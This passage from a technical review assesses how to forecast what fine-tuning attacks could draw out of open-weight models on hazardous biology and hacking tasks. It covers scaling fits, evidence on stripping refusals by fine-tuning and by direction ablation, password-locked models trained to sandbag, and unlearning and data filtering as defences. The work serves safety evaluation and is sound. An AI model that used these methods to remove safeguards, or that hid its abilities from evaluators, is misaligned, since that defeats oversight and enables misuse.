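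A high pass@k is more informative. If an attacker can check answers automatically and retry freely, the unmodified model already solves the task for them. If checking an answer takes a week in a laboratory, the same pass@k is less immediately useful to the attacker, but it still shows that the model sometimes produces correct answers, which training could make more frequent.

### Ranking good answers above flawed ones

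Base models often can't write a usable answer to an open-ended question, so sampling may reveal little about what they know. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, instead test whether a base model can recognise a good answer. Their method, RuDE, uses pairs of answers to the same question, one good (y⁺) and one flawed (y⁻), and defines the score as

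S = the fraction of pairs for which ln p(y⁺ | x) > ln p(y⁻ | x).

Each question comes with a rubric, a list of what an answer must include or avoid. For each pair, Gemini 3 Pro writes one answer that meets every criterion and another of similar length that breaks a chosen few. For a question about cardiac arrest, the flawed answer might recommend the wrong drug but be otherwise sound. GPT-4.1 checks both answers and sends them back for revision until each meets or breaks the intended criteria. The team built 28,683 pairs covering medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing. Human reviewers agreed with the labels on 92% of a sample of 100.

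Li and colleagues scored 16 base models, ranging from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, and compared the scores with how well the finished chat versions wrote answers in the same areas. The correlations were above 0.9. Standard knowledge tests such as MMLU correlated only weakly with the chat versions' performance on medical questions.

They also ran a small training experiment, giving three models 200 steps of reinforcement learning on medical questions. Qwen2.5-14B ranked first, Qwen3-4B second and Qwen2.5-7B last, as their RuDE scores had predicted. A random ordering would be right one time in six. A forecast based on size would have wrongly placed Qwen2.5-7B above Qwen3-4B, but one that favoured the newer model would have got that pair right.

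### How much a correlation of 0.9 shows

As with loss, the wide range of model sizes makes a high correlation easy to obtain. On the easiest instruction-following pairs, the two weakest models (Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-4B) account for about 60% of the variance in RuDE scores across the 16 models. Seven of the others score within eight points of one another.

The correlation to expect within such a group can be estimated. If r is the correlation across all the models, u is the group's spread in RuDE scores as a fraction of the full spread, and the scatter around the line is the same everywhere, then the correlation within the group is

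r′ = r·u / √(r²u² + 1 − r²).

The reported correlation for instruction following is 0.91. The standard deviation of the RuDE scores is about 13 points for all 16 models and 2.6 for the group of seven, so the ratio u is 0.2 and the estimated correlation within the group, r′, is about 0.4. RuDE would then be a weak guide to which of the seven is best.

MMLU scores also rise with model size, but they did not predict the medical results well. This gives RuDE some support, because it shows that a wide range of model sizes doesn't guarantee a high correlation for every measure. But most of the evidence compares base models with their developers' own chat versions. A company that pretrains well probably also has good data and engineers for later training, so the correlation may partly reflect the quality of the company. An attacker would apply their own training, and only one test, on three models,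 gave different models the same training.

Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 39.5% and 43.4% in the four areas, below the 50% expected from guessing. In a side experiment with pairs made by a different method, one base model scored 7%. The formula compares the probabilities of two complete answers, but the researchers also describe showing the model two solved examples and then both answers, labelled A and B. If they counted anything other than a clear A or B as wrong, the score would partly measure whether a model can follow the format through a very long prompt. Weak models would do badly at that too, which would raise the correlation even if they could recognise the better answer.

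### What a hazardous version would require

None of RuDE's tasks was hazardous. Some of its rubrics even reward refusing harmful requests, and a forecast of malicious fine-tuning would have to leave those criteria out. Experts in virology or chemistry would need to write the remaining criteria. The method also needs a generator that can answer a dangerous question faultlessly and without refusing, and a checker that can spot a single wrong step. Li and colleagues could rely on earlier evidence that GPT-4.1's judgments of medical answers match those of human experts. An evaluator would have to establish the same match separately for laboratory work on pathogens.

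The finished pairs would be dangerous because the good answers contain hazardous instructions and because the pairs could be used to train a model to prefer correct instructions to subtly wrong ones. Harmless laboratory procedures with one inserted error would be safer and much easier to produce, but simple editing can leave clues to which version is flawed. When Li and colleagues had a model rewrite only the relevant passage of a good answer, base models with 30 billion and 235 billion total parameters picked out the flawed version almost equally often (79.2% and 80.6%). The researchers attribute this to visible joins in the edited text, so an evaluator would need to rewrite the whole procedure.

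Pass@k usually involves too many answers for people to grade, so grading has to be automatic. Sampling 256 answers for each of TroubleshootingBench's 52 procedures would produce 13,312 answers per model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, recommends having a program check answers wherever the task allows it, since a program gives consistent scores and is harder to fool than a learned grader. A program can check answers to hacking challenges, which OpenAI used to train gpt-oss. Most open-ended questions about wet-lab work can't be checked this way, so a model has to grade the answers. Small grading errors then add up over many samples. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, and its errors are independent, a model that never gives a correct answer will have a pass@256 of 92%. Experts should therefore check a sample of the accepted answers, especially on problems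 where the grader accepted only one or two.

Nobody appears to have checked either pass@k or RuDE scores against the results of equal-budget attacks on a hazardous task.

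## Statistical fits across many existing models

The signals covered so far all require testing the model in question. Another approach uses the scores of other models. Public leaderboards list results for thousands of models, including many fine-tuned ones. An evaluator can fit a curve to those results, find where the new model falls on it and read off a likely score.

A curve of score against pretraining compute fits poorly across developers, because some developers get much more ability than others from the same compute.

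### Observational scaling

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) describes each model by its abilities instead of its compute. It uses scores for 77 base models from 21 families (the Llama 2 family, for example, has models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). The scores come from eight standard tests covering general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, truthfulness, programming and languages other than English. A separate analysis uses chat models, which bring the total to about 100.

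Scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together, so a few numbers can summarise all eight. Ruan and colleagues found those numbers with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions along which models differ most. If B_{i,m} is the error rate of model m on test i, then

B_{i,m} ≈ γᵢ·S_m,

where S_m is a short list of ability scores for the model and γᵢ is the test's weight on each of them. Three ability scores captured about 97% of the variation between models, and one alone captured nearly 80%. That one is roughly a weighted average of all the tests. The other two mainly reflect reasoning and programming.

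Within a family f, ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of pretraining compute C:

S_m ≈ θ_f·log C_m + ν_f.

The constants θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently that family turns compute into ability. For the main ability score, this line explained over 90% of the variation within each family the researchers checked.

The last step links ability to the task of interest. If E_m is the error rate on that task, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the fitted curve is

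E_m ≈ h·σ(β·S_m + α), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here h sets the curve's height, and β and α are fitted to the models with known scores. A forecast for a new model needs only its scores on the eight tests, so the method also works when a developer keeps the compute secret.

To make the results easier to read, Ruan and colleagues convert ability into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. For a task of unscrambling words, their formula for accuracy Y is

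ln(Y / (1 − Y)) = 2.00 × log₁₀ C̄ − 6.11,

with the Llama-equivalent compute C̄ in units of 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A model as able as Llama 2 7B (C̄ = 84) should get about 9% right, and one as able as Llama 2 70B (C̄ = 840) about 44%.

The team usually fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the performance of the other 30. On tasks that show emergence, these forecasts were much more accurate than forecasts based on compute alone.

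They also forecast results on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model takes a series of actions. They fitted the curve to weaker chat models and used it to predict the scores of GPT-4 on both collections and Claude 2 on AgentBench. The forecasts, which depended heavily on programming ability, were accurate even though the held-out models scored more than 10 points above the rest, but this tested very few models. When the researchers instead held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low, which is the dangerous kind of error for an evaluator worried about hacking.

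The study's post-training methods were chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and self-consistency, which takes the most common of several such answers. On school mathematics, weaker models' results predicted how well stronger models would do with each method, and showed that the benefit of chain-of-thought grows faster with ability than that of self-consistency. Neither method changes the weights, and Ruan and colleagues leave fine-tuning to future work, so their success is only indirect support for forecasting the result of a fine-tuning attack.

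The study's one unusual strength is that the team published its fitted formulas in May 2024 and in September checked them against 20 newer models, the largest being Llama 3.1 405B. Most forecasts held up reasonably well. The method did worse on writing words in phonetic symbols, possibly because the eight tests didn't cover the skills involved. The tests also don't cover laboratory work.

### From the average to the upper edge

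A curve of this kind runs through the middle of the data, so it is the wrong estimate to use for misuse risk. Suppose people have published 100 fine-tuned versions of a base model. Most score about 35% on a hacking test, but the best five score 60%. If the danger threshold is 50%, the average trend puts the model safely below it, even though an attacker can download one of the best five or copy its training method.

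An upper quantile is more relevant. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models fall below, as a function of pretraining compute. It uses about 5,000 existing leaderboard results and more than 2,000 new evaluations, for models from 2022 to March 2026. Most of these models are post-trained, meaning they were trained further after pretraining to follow instructions, reason or specialise. Each is assigned the pretraining compute of its base model.

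For each benchmark they fitted the curve

q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(a + bz), with z = log₁₀ C and b ≥ 0.

It starts at a floor of y₀, can rise by at most L, and never falls as compute increases. Ordinary least squares would pull this curve towards the many mediocre models, so the team used a lopsided loss. For a model whose score lies u above the curve (or below it, if u is negative), the loss is

ℓ(u) = (1/κ)·ln(1 + e^(κu)) + (τ − 1)·u,

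with τ = 0.98 and κ = 50. Except very close to the curve, this is about 0.98u for a model above it and 0.02|u| for a model below. A model above the curve therefore pulls on it 49 times as hard as one below, and the curve settles where roughly 2% of models are above it. A small penalty on the parameters keeps the fit stable.

### How well the boundary held up

Zhang and colleagues tested the curves on later models. They divided the leaderboard models into four periods (before July 2024 and each of the next three quarters), fitted the curve to one period, and measured the share of models in the next period that fell below it. If 95% fall below the curve when the target is 98%, the coverage error is 3 percentage points. The table gives the average size of this error over six benchmarks and three pairs of periods.

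| Type of curve | Error in the period used for fitting | Error in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| A constant that ignores compute | 4.12 | 3.60 |
| A separate constant for each band of compute | 1.66 | 2.81 |
| A flexible rising curve | 1.83 | 2.41 |
| The sigmoid curve above | 1.84 | 2.21 |

An average error of 2.21 points is large for a curve meant to leave only 2% of models above it. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so it can be at most 2 points too high. The average must therefore include cases in which more than 4% of the new models scored above the curve, over twice the intended share. Coverage also doesn't measure how far above the curve those models were. A constant that ignored compute did only 1.4 points worse.

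Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve without splitting the models by date. For a base model pretrained with 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than Llama 2 70B, it gave 54% on the hardest competition problems in the MATH benchmark. About one in fifty post-trained models with that much pretraining compute should score higher. The corresponding figures were 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 83% on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions.

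### Knowledge tests, reasoning tests and hazardous tasks

The most useful finding for forecasting an attack is that base models were already close to this boundary on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below it on MATH and IFEval. Post-training therefore greatly improves a model's mathematics and instruction following but adds little to what it can recall.

Hazardous tasks probably divide in a similar way. WMDP mostly tests recall, so a base model's score plus a modest margin may reasonably forecast its score after ordinary post-training. This assumes the model can already handle multiple-choice questions, which older base models such as Pythia could not. It also assumes the attacker does not add new knowledge by, for instance, training the model on virology papers.

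Debugging a failed experiment or chaining exploits across a network seems more like mathematics, since the model has to reason through many steps. A base model's score on these tasks could therefore greatly underestimate its performance after post-training. The analogy is plausible, but nobody has measured the gap between base and post-trained models on hazardous tasks at this scale. Results on MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, support the concern. Larger base models scored no better on it than smaller ones, but clearly outperformed them after post-training.

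*No Second Run* (2026) describes the development of 801-30B-A3B, a model trained from scratch that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Its developers also decided that rankings by base score do not hold after post-training, so they judged checkpoints partly by how much each gained from very small fine-tuning runs. The base model scored below Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but after light supervised tuning it had a higher average on four agent benchmarks than several fully post-trained models, including the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

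The usual estimate of training compute, six operations per parameter per token, gives about 2 × 10²³ operations for this model, a fifth of the 10²⁴ in the example above. Its pretraining also included 134 billion tokens of agent data, much of it records of agents fixing software. These data may explain the result better than any general rule about base models, and a fit based on compute alone cannot take them into account.

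### The mathematics boundary kept moving

For four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the boundary was fairly stable, with coverage errors within 2 points. On MATH, new models kept exceeding the old boundary. Zhang and colleagues also evaluated about 2,400 models missing from the leaderboard. These mostly stayed below the earlier boundaries. The main exceptions were again on MATH, where the improvement came mainly from models with a lot of pretraining compute.

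In a separate fit based on model size and release date, the 0.98 quantile of MATH scores for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%.

Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ operations, the same compute as the earlier reading from the pooled curve. At that scale, the pooled curve and the newer fit nearly agree on MMLU-Pro, at 56% and 52%, but they give 54% and 94% on MATH. The 40-point gap is only a rough guide because the fits use different inputs. Still, a developer who relied on the pooled curve would have greatly underestimated what recent post-training could do on MATH.

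If skill at troubleshooting or hacking follows the same pattern as skill at mathematics, a fit to last year's models will produce false negatives, and evaluators will need to refit it often. Even then there will be a delay, because the data will reflect a new training method only after models that use it have beaten the old curve. Ivanov's formula for converting loss into general ability drifted in the same direction.

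### What public models leave out

The most serious weakness is that developers did not build these models for hazardous tasks. Many developers work hard to raise mathematics scores, so the upper quantile on MATH reflects many serious attempts. Hardly anyone publishes a model tuned to troubleshoot virology experiments, so an upper quantile on that task would mostly describe models built for other purposes, some of which would refuse to answer. That quantile could be perfectly calibrated for public models and still be far below what a determined attacker could reach.

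Compute estimates are another source of error. Outsiders have to work them out from the number of parameters and training tokens, and developers don't always disclose both. The estimates can also leave out compute that other models used to write some of the training text. This is probably why Ruan and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi models were far more capable than their compute suggested. On a curve as steep as the one for unscrambling words, doubling the compute figure raises a forecast from 44% to 58%.

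Compute also seems to track only part of what models can do. When Zhang and colleagues reduced their six benchmarks to three components, only the main one clearly rose with compute. Among leading closed models, GPQA scores rose with compute but mathematics scores did not. A hazardous skill that depends on the other two components could vary a lot between models with the same compute.

Contamination, where test questions leak into training data, can make a forecast too high or too low. If models have trained on the hazardous-capability test, the boundary will be too high and produce false alarms. If the leaked questions come from the general tests that Ruan and colleagues use as inputs, older models will look more able than they are, and the fit may underestimate an uncontaminated new model that has the same ability but scores lower on those tests. Zhang and colleagues looked for inflated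 scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by comparing 90 models' results with their scores on an older benchmark. Models released after the competition did slightly better than expected, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.15).

All these fits assume a stable relationship between general ability and ability in the hazardous domain, which can fail for specialised models. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its Epoch Capabilities Index despite being very capable in their own field. Conversely, a model whose training data was filtered to remove hazardous biology may know less about it than predicted from its general scores. The fit would then overestimate the model's ability at release. Whether it also overestimates ability after fine-tuning depends on how easily an attacker can restore that knowledge.

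### An upper quantile is not a worst case

The 0.98 quantile does not depend on how far the top 2% of models score above it. Zhang and colleagues chose it over the maximum partly because the maximum depends on how many people tried and can be determined by a single odd result. One version of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 83% on a set of hard reasoning tasks and 48% on MATH, while the next best versions scored 36% and 8%. The high-scoring version has "Benchmaxx" in its name, so it may have been trained on the tests.

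A company planning its compute budget can reasonably set such a model aside, but when the concern is misuse, one exceptional model is enough to do harm if its ability is real. The leaderboard had 197 models derived from Llama 3 8B in the first quarter of 2025 alone, and 2% of those is about four models.

The chance of beating the boundary also grows with the number of attempts. If an attacker tries n recipes whose results are independent draws from the same distribution as the public models, the chance that at least one beats it is

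1 − 0.98ⁿ.

The chance that at least one randomly chosen recipe works passes 50% at 35 attempts and reaches 87% at 100. A skilled attacker would not choose at random, so the real chance could be higher. The fitted boundary also leaves out the attacker's budget. It combines hobbyists' weekend projects with the work of large companies, and it can't be used to estimate how much further an attacker would get with another $100,000.

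One way to estimate a ceiling more directly is to follow a training run and extrapolate it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) does this for reinforcement learning with the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)·σ(γ·(log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_mid)).

In this formula, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the score before that training, A is the score the run approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the halfway point, and γ sets the steepness. Across ten runs, A ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and pretraining loss explained 90% of its variation. The rank correlation between loss and A was weaker, at −0.73, so loss may have separated weak runs from strong ones better than it ordered the runs in between.

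These models had only 20 million parameters. The researchers could not fit A for larger models because each run would have needed roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning to level off. A is also the limit of only one training recipe, so fine-tuning with a different recipe could produce higher capability.

A developer could combine the two ideas by attacking about a dozen small models on equal budgets, then using Ruan and colleagues' method to relate their post-attack scores to general ability. A dozen might be enough, since 12 well-chosen models gave Ruan and colleagues nearly the same curves for school mathematics as all 47 did. The forecast would then apply to tuned models and a specified attacker. It would still be too low if the attacks were weak, and nobody appears to have tried this approach on a hazardous task.

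### Fits for cyberattack and biology

The closest published work on cyberattack comes from Epoch AI. Its method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, places models and benchmarks on one scale. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

σ(a_b·(c_m − d_b)),

where c_m is the model's capability, d_b is the benchmark's difficulty and a_b is its slope. Fitting all of these together allows comparisons between models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models link them. Where a benchmark's slope is steep, a small error in capability becomes a large error in the predicted score.

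For most subjects, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates only each model's capability, using benchmarks from that subject. The cyber version also uses security benchmarks that are not in the general index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks this way and compared new models with the linear trend since early 2025. Extending that trend would have underestimated the hacking ability of two models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of it (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

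Those errors are in months and don't convert neatly into percentage points on any one test, partly because the benchmarks saturate quickly. Mythos Preview essentially saturated Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, so scores there could no longer separate it from rivals. The underlying tests also have different rules, with some allowing a single attempt and others up to 16. They mainly measure how well a model exploits a known flaw, and Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding new flaws in source code.

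This trend follows release dates and describes models as their developers tuned them, so it offers little direct evidence about what an attacker could add. It also doesn't carry over directly to open-weight models. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones in general ability since January 2026. On hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put recent open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations measure the gap differently, but open models may be somewhat weaker at hacking than their general scores imply. AISI's figures also suggest that any correction for this would have needed updating within about a year.

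Nobody appears to have published a comparable fit with measured errors for hazardous biology. The closest substitute is Zhang and colleagues' boundary for GPQA, whose questions include graduate-level biology and chemistry. That boundary was one of the stable ones, but it describes exam answers by models that mostly had no special training in either subject.

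## Models whose hazardous knowledge was removed or hidden

These forecasts become less reliable when a developer has deliberately lowered a model's scores on tests of hazardous knowledge. A model may score near chance on a biology test because it refuses to answer, or because it imitates a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Its developer may also have tried to remove the knowledge after training (unlearning), or left the relevant text out of pretraining. Fine-tuning on a few examples can stop a model from refusing, but a model that never read about a subject has to learn it from the fine-tuning data.

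### Refusals

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI measured how much hazardous ability refusals conceal. They tested chat models from two open-weight families, Llama 3 (1 to 405 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), before and after removing the models' refusals.

They stripped refusals in two ways. One was fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The other, refusal ablation, requires no training. It compares a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction r that goes with refusing, then changes the weight matrices W so that no layer can write anything along that direction:

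W′ = W − r·rᵀ·W / ‖r‖².

The team measured knowledge and willingness separately. For knowledge, they used WMDP and took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a refusal couldn't hide it. For willingness, they asked open-ended questions about weapons and cyberattacks, 283 of them on biological weapons, and had a language model judge whether each answer complied. They multiplied accuracy by the compliance rate to estimate "effective dangerous capabilities".

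In the Llama family, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. Removing refusals hardly changed accuracy but raised compliance from under 5% in most of the released models to as much as 95%. Most released models therefore scored below 0.05 on the combined measure (accuracy times compliance) regardless of size, while scores for the models with refusals removed rose with size. At 95% compliance, the smallest model would score 0.52 and the largest 0.81. A developer who tested only the released versions would have missed this trend almost entirely.

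The combined measure overstates the capability of weak models, because a model with no relevant knowledge that always complied would still score 0.25 by guessing. It also measures accuracy on harmless quiz questions but compliance on dangerous ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer the dangerous ones less accurately.

Option probabilities are still a good signal, since they revealed before any attack the knowledge that the models would show after it. But neither method of stripping refusals was designed to teach the models biology, so the scores afterwards are not an upper limit on what fine-tuning could achieve. Fine-tuning to strip refusals also lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while refusal ablation barely affected it. An evaluator who strips refusals by fine-tuning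 and then grades written answers may therefore underestimate the model's capability.

### Password-locked models

Evaluators can see when a model refuses to answer, but a model that hides its ability by attempting every question and getting most of them wrong looks incapable. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained strong models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated one with a billion parameters. The team then tried to recover the strong performance without the password.

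With ordinary prompts, the model performed only as well as the weak model. For MMLU, the team had trained the model to answer badly even when the prompt included a correctly solved example. A few-shot score can therefore miss an ability completely if the developer has trained the model to ignore the examples.

A little supervised fine-tuning recovered most of the capability that prompting did not. On tasks with long answers (programming, mathematics and explaining errors in code), a single good demonstration was often enough, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because a model learns less from a one-letter answer than from a full solution. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. Training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, made the locked model better than Llama 7B but often left it far below its own hidden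 capability.

Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked the model's abilities in the others, usually even when each area had its own password. Training on a subject that the lock had never covered was much less effective.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and code critiques, as long as the locked model's weak answers were sometimes right. It did worse in mathematics, where the imitated model solved very few problems, and it failed completely when the locked model produced random tokens. A low pass@k would have been a false negative for any attacker who had one worked solution.

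All of these locks came from fine-tuning, which may change a model only superficially. In a toy experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with 18 million parameters to apply simple functions to strings of digits. Models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, though still not much. The researchers also warn that hidden abilities may be harder to draw out of real models, because they trained their own models to be good at the task before hiding the skill.

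In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) review attacks on safeguarded models and also conclude that fine-tuning on a few examples draws out latent abilities especially efficiently. By then, the best defences added after pretraining had withstood fine-tuning on only dozens or hundreds of examples.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge rather than hide it, and relearning attacks test whether it has. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* examines whether a measurement made before such an attack can predict how much knowledge will return.

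The measurement uses Fisher information. For weight θᵢ and a set of texts D,

Fᵢ = (1/|D|) × the sum over x in D of (∂L(x)/∂θᵢ)²,

where L(x) is the model's loss on text x. The derivative gives the change in loss from a small change in that weight, so Fᵢ is large when the weight strongly affects predictions about those texts. The evaluator calculates the whole list of values for the original model (F) and for the unlearned one (F′), then reports

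shift = 100% × ‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖.

The researchers measured this shift on hazardous texts, on related texts the model was supposed to remember, and on general text from Wikipedia. They applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B, aiming to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. They then gave 11 of the resulting models the same amount of relearning. The table groups those 11 by how unlearning had changed them.

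| Effect of unlearning | Models | Shift on hazardous text | Shift on general text | Accuracy regained, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no change | 3 | up to 0.08% | 0.2% to 0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Change mostly within the subject area | 5 | 6.1% to 7.6% | 0.2% to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Damage throughout the model | 3 | 2.8% to 14.2% | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0 to 1.2 |

Across all 11 models, the shift on hazardous text had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy regained (p = 0.03). Without the three badly damaged models, the Pearson correlation was 0.76 (p = 0.028). The rank correlation for these eight models was 0.68, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.062).

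This correlation is weak support for a forecast. Three of the eight models had barely changed, so they had almost nothing to regain. The other five had shifts between 6.1% and 7.6%. The correlation therefore mostly separates models that unlearning affected from models that it didn't. The model with the largest shift, produced by a method called DPO, had lost only 9% of its original accuracy on the hazardous questions, so it had little to recover.

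The loss of accuracy might predict recovery just as well as the Fisher shift. Of the eight models, the one treated with Adaptive-RMU had lost the most accuracy (54%) and also regained the most (30 points).

Calculating the shift also requires the original model, which a developer has but an outsider who downloads the unlearned weights usually doesn't. A developer could also test the original model directly and use its score as a rough forecast of what an attacker could restore.

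The shift on general text is more convincing as a way to distinguish successful unlearning from general damage. The three models with damage throughout regained almost no hazardous capability, which could be mistaken for successful unlearning. But their general abilities had collapsed, so they would be of little use to anyone, including an attacker.

The same experiments show that loss can be very misleading after unlearning. RMU, a widely used method, trains a model to produce random-looking activations on hazardous text while preserving its activations on other text. It raised perplexity on the hazardous texts about 10,000-fold, yet relearning restored 27 points of accuracy. DPO raised perplexity by a factor of about 10³¹ but removed only 9% of the accuracy. An evaluator relying on loss would have concluded that DPO had removed all of the hazardous knowledge, although the model could still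 answer most of the questions it had answered before.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Hazardous knowledge should be harder to restore in a model trained on filtered data, because the model never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on hazardous biology. They used a language model to compile a list of 6,178 suspicious terms from relevant papers. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. A weaker filter used a classifier in the final phase to put back flagged documents that looked harmless.

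The team also had to change the test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, and the unfiltered model had scored just over 50%. They dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. In a second test, they presented each option to the model separately and compared the probabilities it gave them. Strong filtering lowered the score from 43.0% to 35.4% on the first test, and from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the level of guessing, on the second.

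The attack fine-tuned models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from papers about hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted it throughout, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore their hazardous knowledge either.

Circuit breaking, one of the alternatives to filtering, trains a model so that hazardous text produces activations unrelated to the original ones. Before fine-tuning, it looked safer than filtering on the multiple-choice test, both with and without 16 solved examples in the prompt. But its protection failed sooner under adversarial fine-tuning, and even training on the Wikipedia text quickly removed it. Ranking these models by few-shot score would therefore have given the wrong order for how well they resist fine-tuning.

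This attack was small for a serious attacker. Each run took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which costs about $100 at an illustrative $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 steps could easily run thousands more, and suggest that good data would be the main obstacle. They cite a cost of over $200,000 to create the WMDP data sets and tests. But an attacker who already has the right documents might not need the model to memorise them. The filtered models could answer questions well when the prompt contained a paper's abstract, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with relevant text in the prompt.

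The models were also weak for their size, and the tests measured only factual knowledge. OpenAI saw no benefit when it halved several of gpt-oss's biology data sets, so the result may depend on removing nearly all of the relevant text.

### Filtering individual tokens

A document filter must either discard a whole article because of a few hazardous sentences or keep those sentences with the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous skills, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge as a harmless substitute while preserving knowledge of biology. Loss masking kept medical tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them. Token removal also replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

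They expressed the effect on medical loss as wasted compute. First they plotted the losses of unfiltered models against their training compute, with both axes on logarithmic scales, and joined the points with straight lines. Suppose a filtered model's loss L lies between the losses L₁ and L₂ of two unfiltered models trained with compute C₁ and C₂. The compute that would give an unfiltered model the same loss, C*, comes from

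log C* = log C₁ + (log C₂ − log C₁) × (log L₁ − log L) / (log L₁ − log L₂).

The slowdown is the filtered model's actual compute divided by C*. In an invented example, unfiltered models trained with 1 and 10 units of compute have losses of 3.0 and 2.5, and a filtered model trained with 100 units has a loss of 2.74. C* is about 3.1 units, so the slowdown is about 32-fold. Unlike the curve-based conversion, this method doesn't require an estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited compute.

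At the largest size, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. The second figure is probably less certain than it looks, because it seems to depend on extrapolating to an unfiltered model smaller than any in the series. If the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, as is usual in such experiments, the largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest.

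Rathi and Radford attacked the models by fine-tuning them on medical papers until their loss matched that of an unfiltered model. They also attacked a model that had learned medicine normally and then gone through RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking took 3 times as many, and token removal took 13 times as many. Yet the RMU model started with a substantially higher loss than the filtered models.

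### Whether weak signals mean slow recovery

The table lists the main cases. The attacks differed in budget and in how success was measured, so only the three medical models' recovery times are directly comparable.

| What the developer did | Signal before the attack | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, Llama 3 | Compliance usually under 5%, but 55% to 85% accuracy from option probabilities | Compliance of up to 95% after 51 examples |
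| Password lock | About the score of a much weaker model | Most of the skill back, often after one demonstration (a few hundred for MMLU) |
| Unlearning with RMU, Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity on hazardous text up about 10,000-fold | 27 points of accuracy regained |
| Strong document filter, biology | 35.4% and 24.4% on the two tests | Resistance through 10,000 steps |
| Unlearning with RMU, medicine | Higher loss than the filtered models | Fastest recovery of the three medical models |
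| Document filter, medicine | Loss equivalent to a 30-fold slowdown | 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU |
| Token removal, medicine | Loss equivalent to a 7,000-fold slowdown | 13 times as many tokens as RMU |

Among filtered models, higher loss went with slower recovery, but loss greatly exaggerated the difference. Measured by loss, token removal produced a slowdown more than 200 times that of document filtering, while the attack needed only about nine times as many tokens. Loss put filtering and unlearning in the wrong order, since the RMU model had higher loss but recovered faster. RMU had trained the model to process medical text badly but seems to have left much of what the model had learned in the weights, so the attacker mainly had to reverse a recent change.

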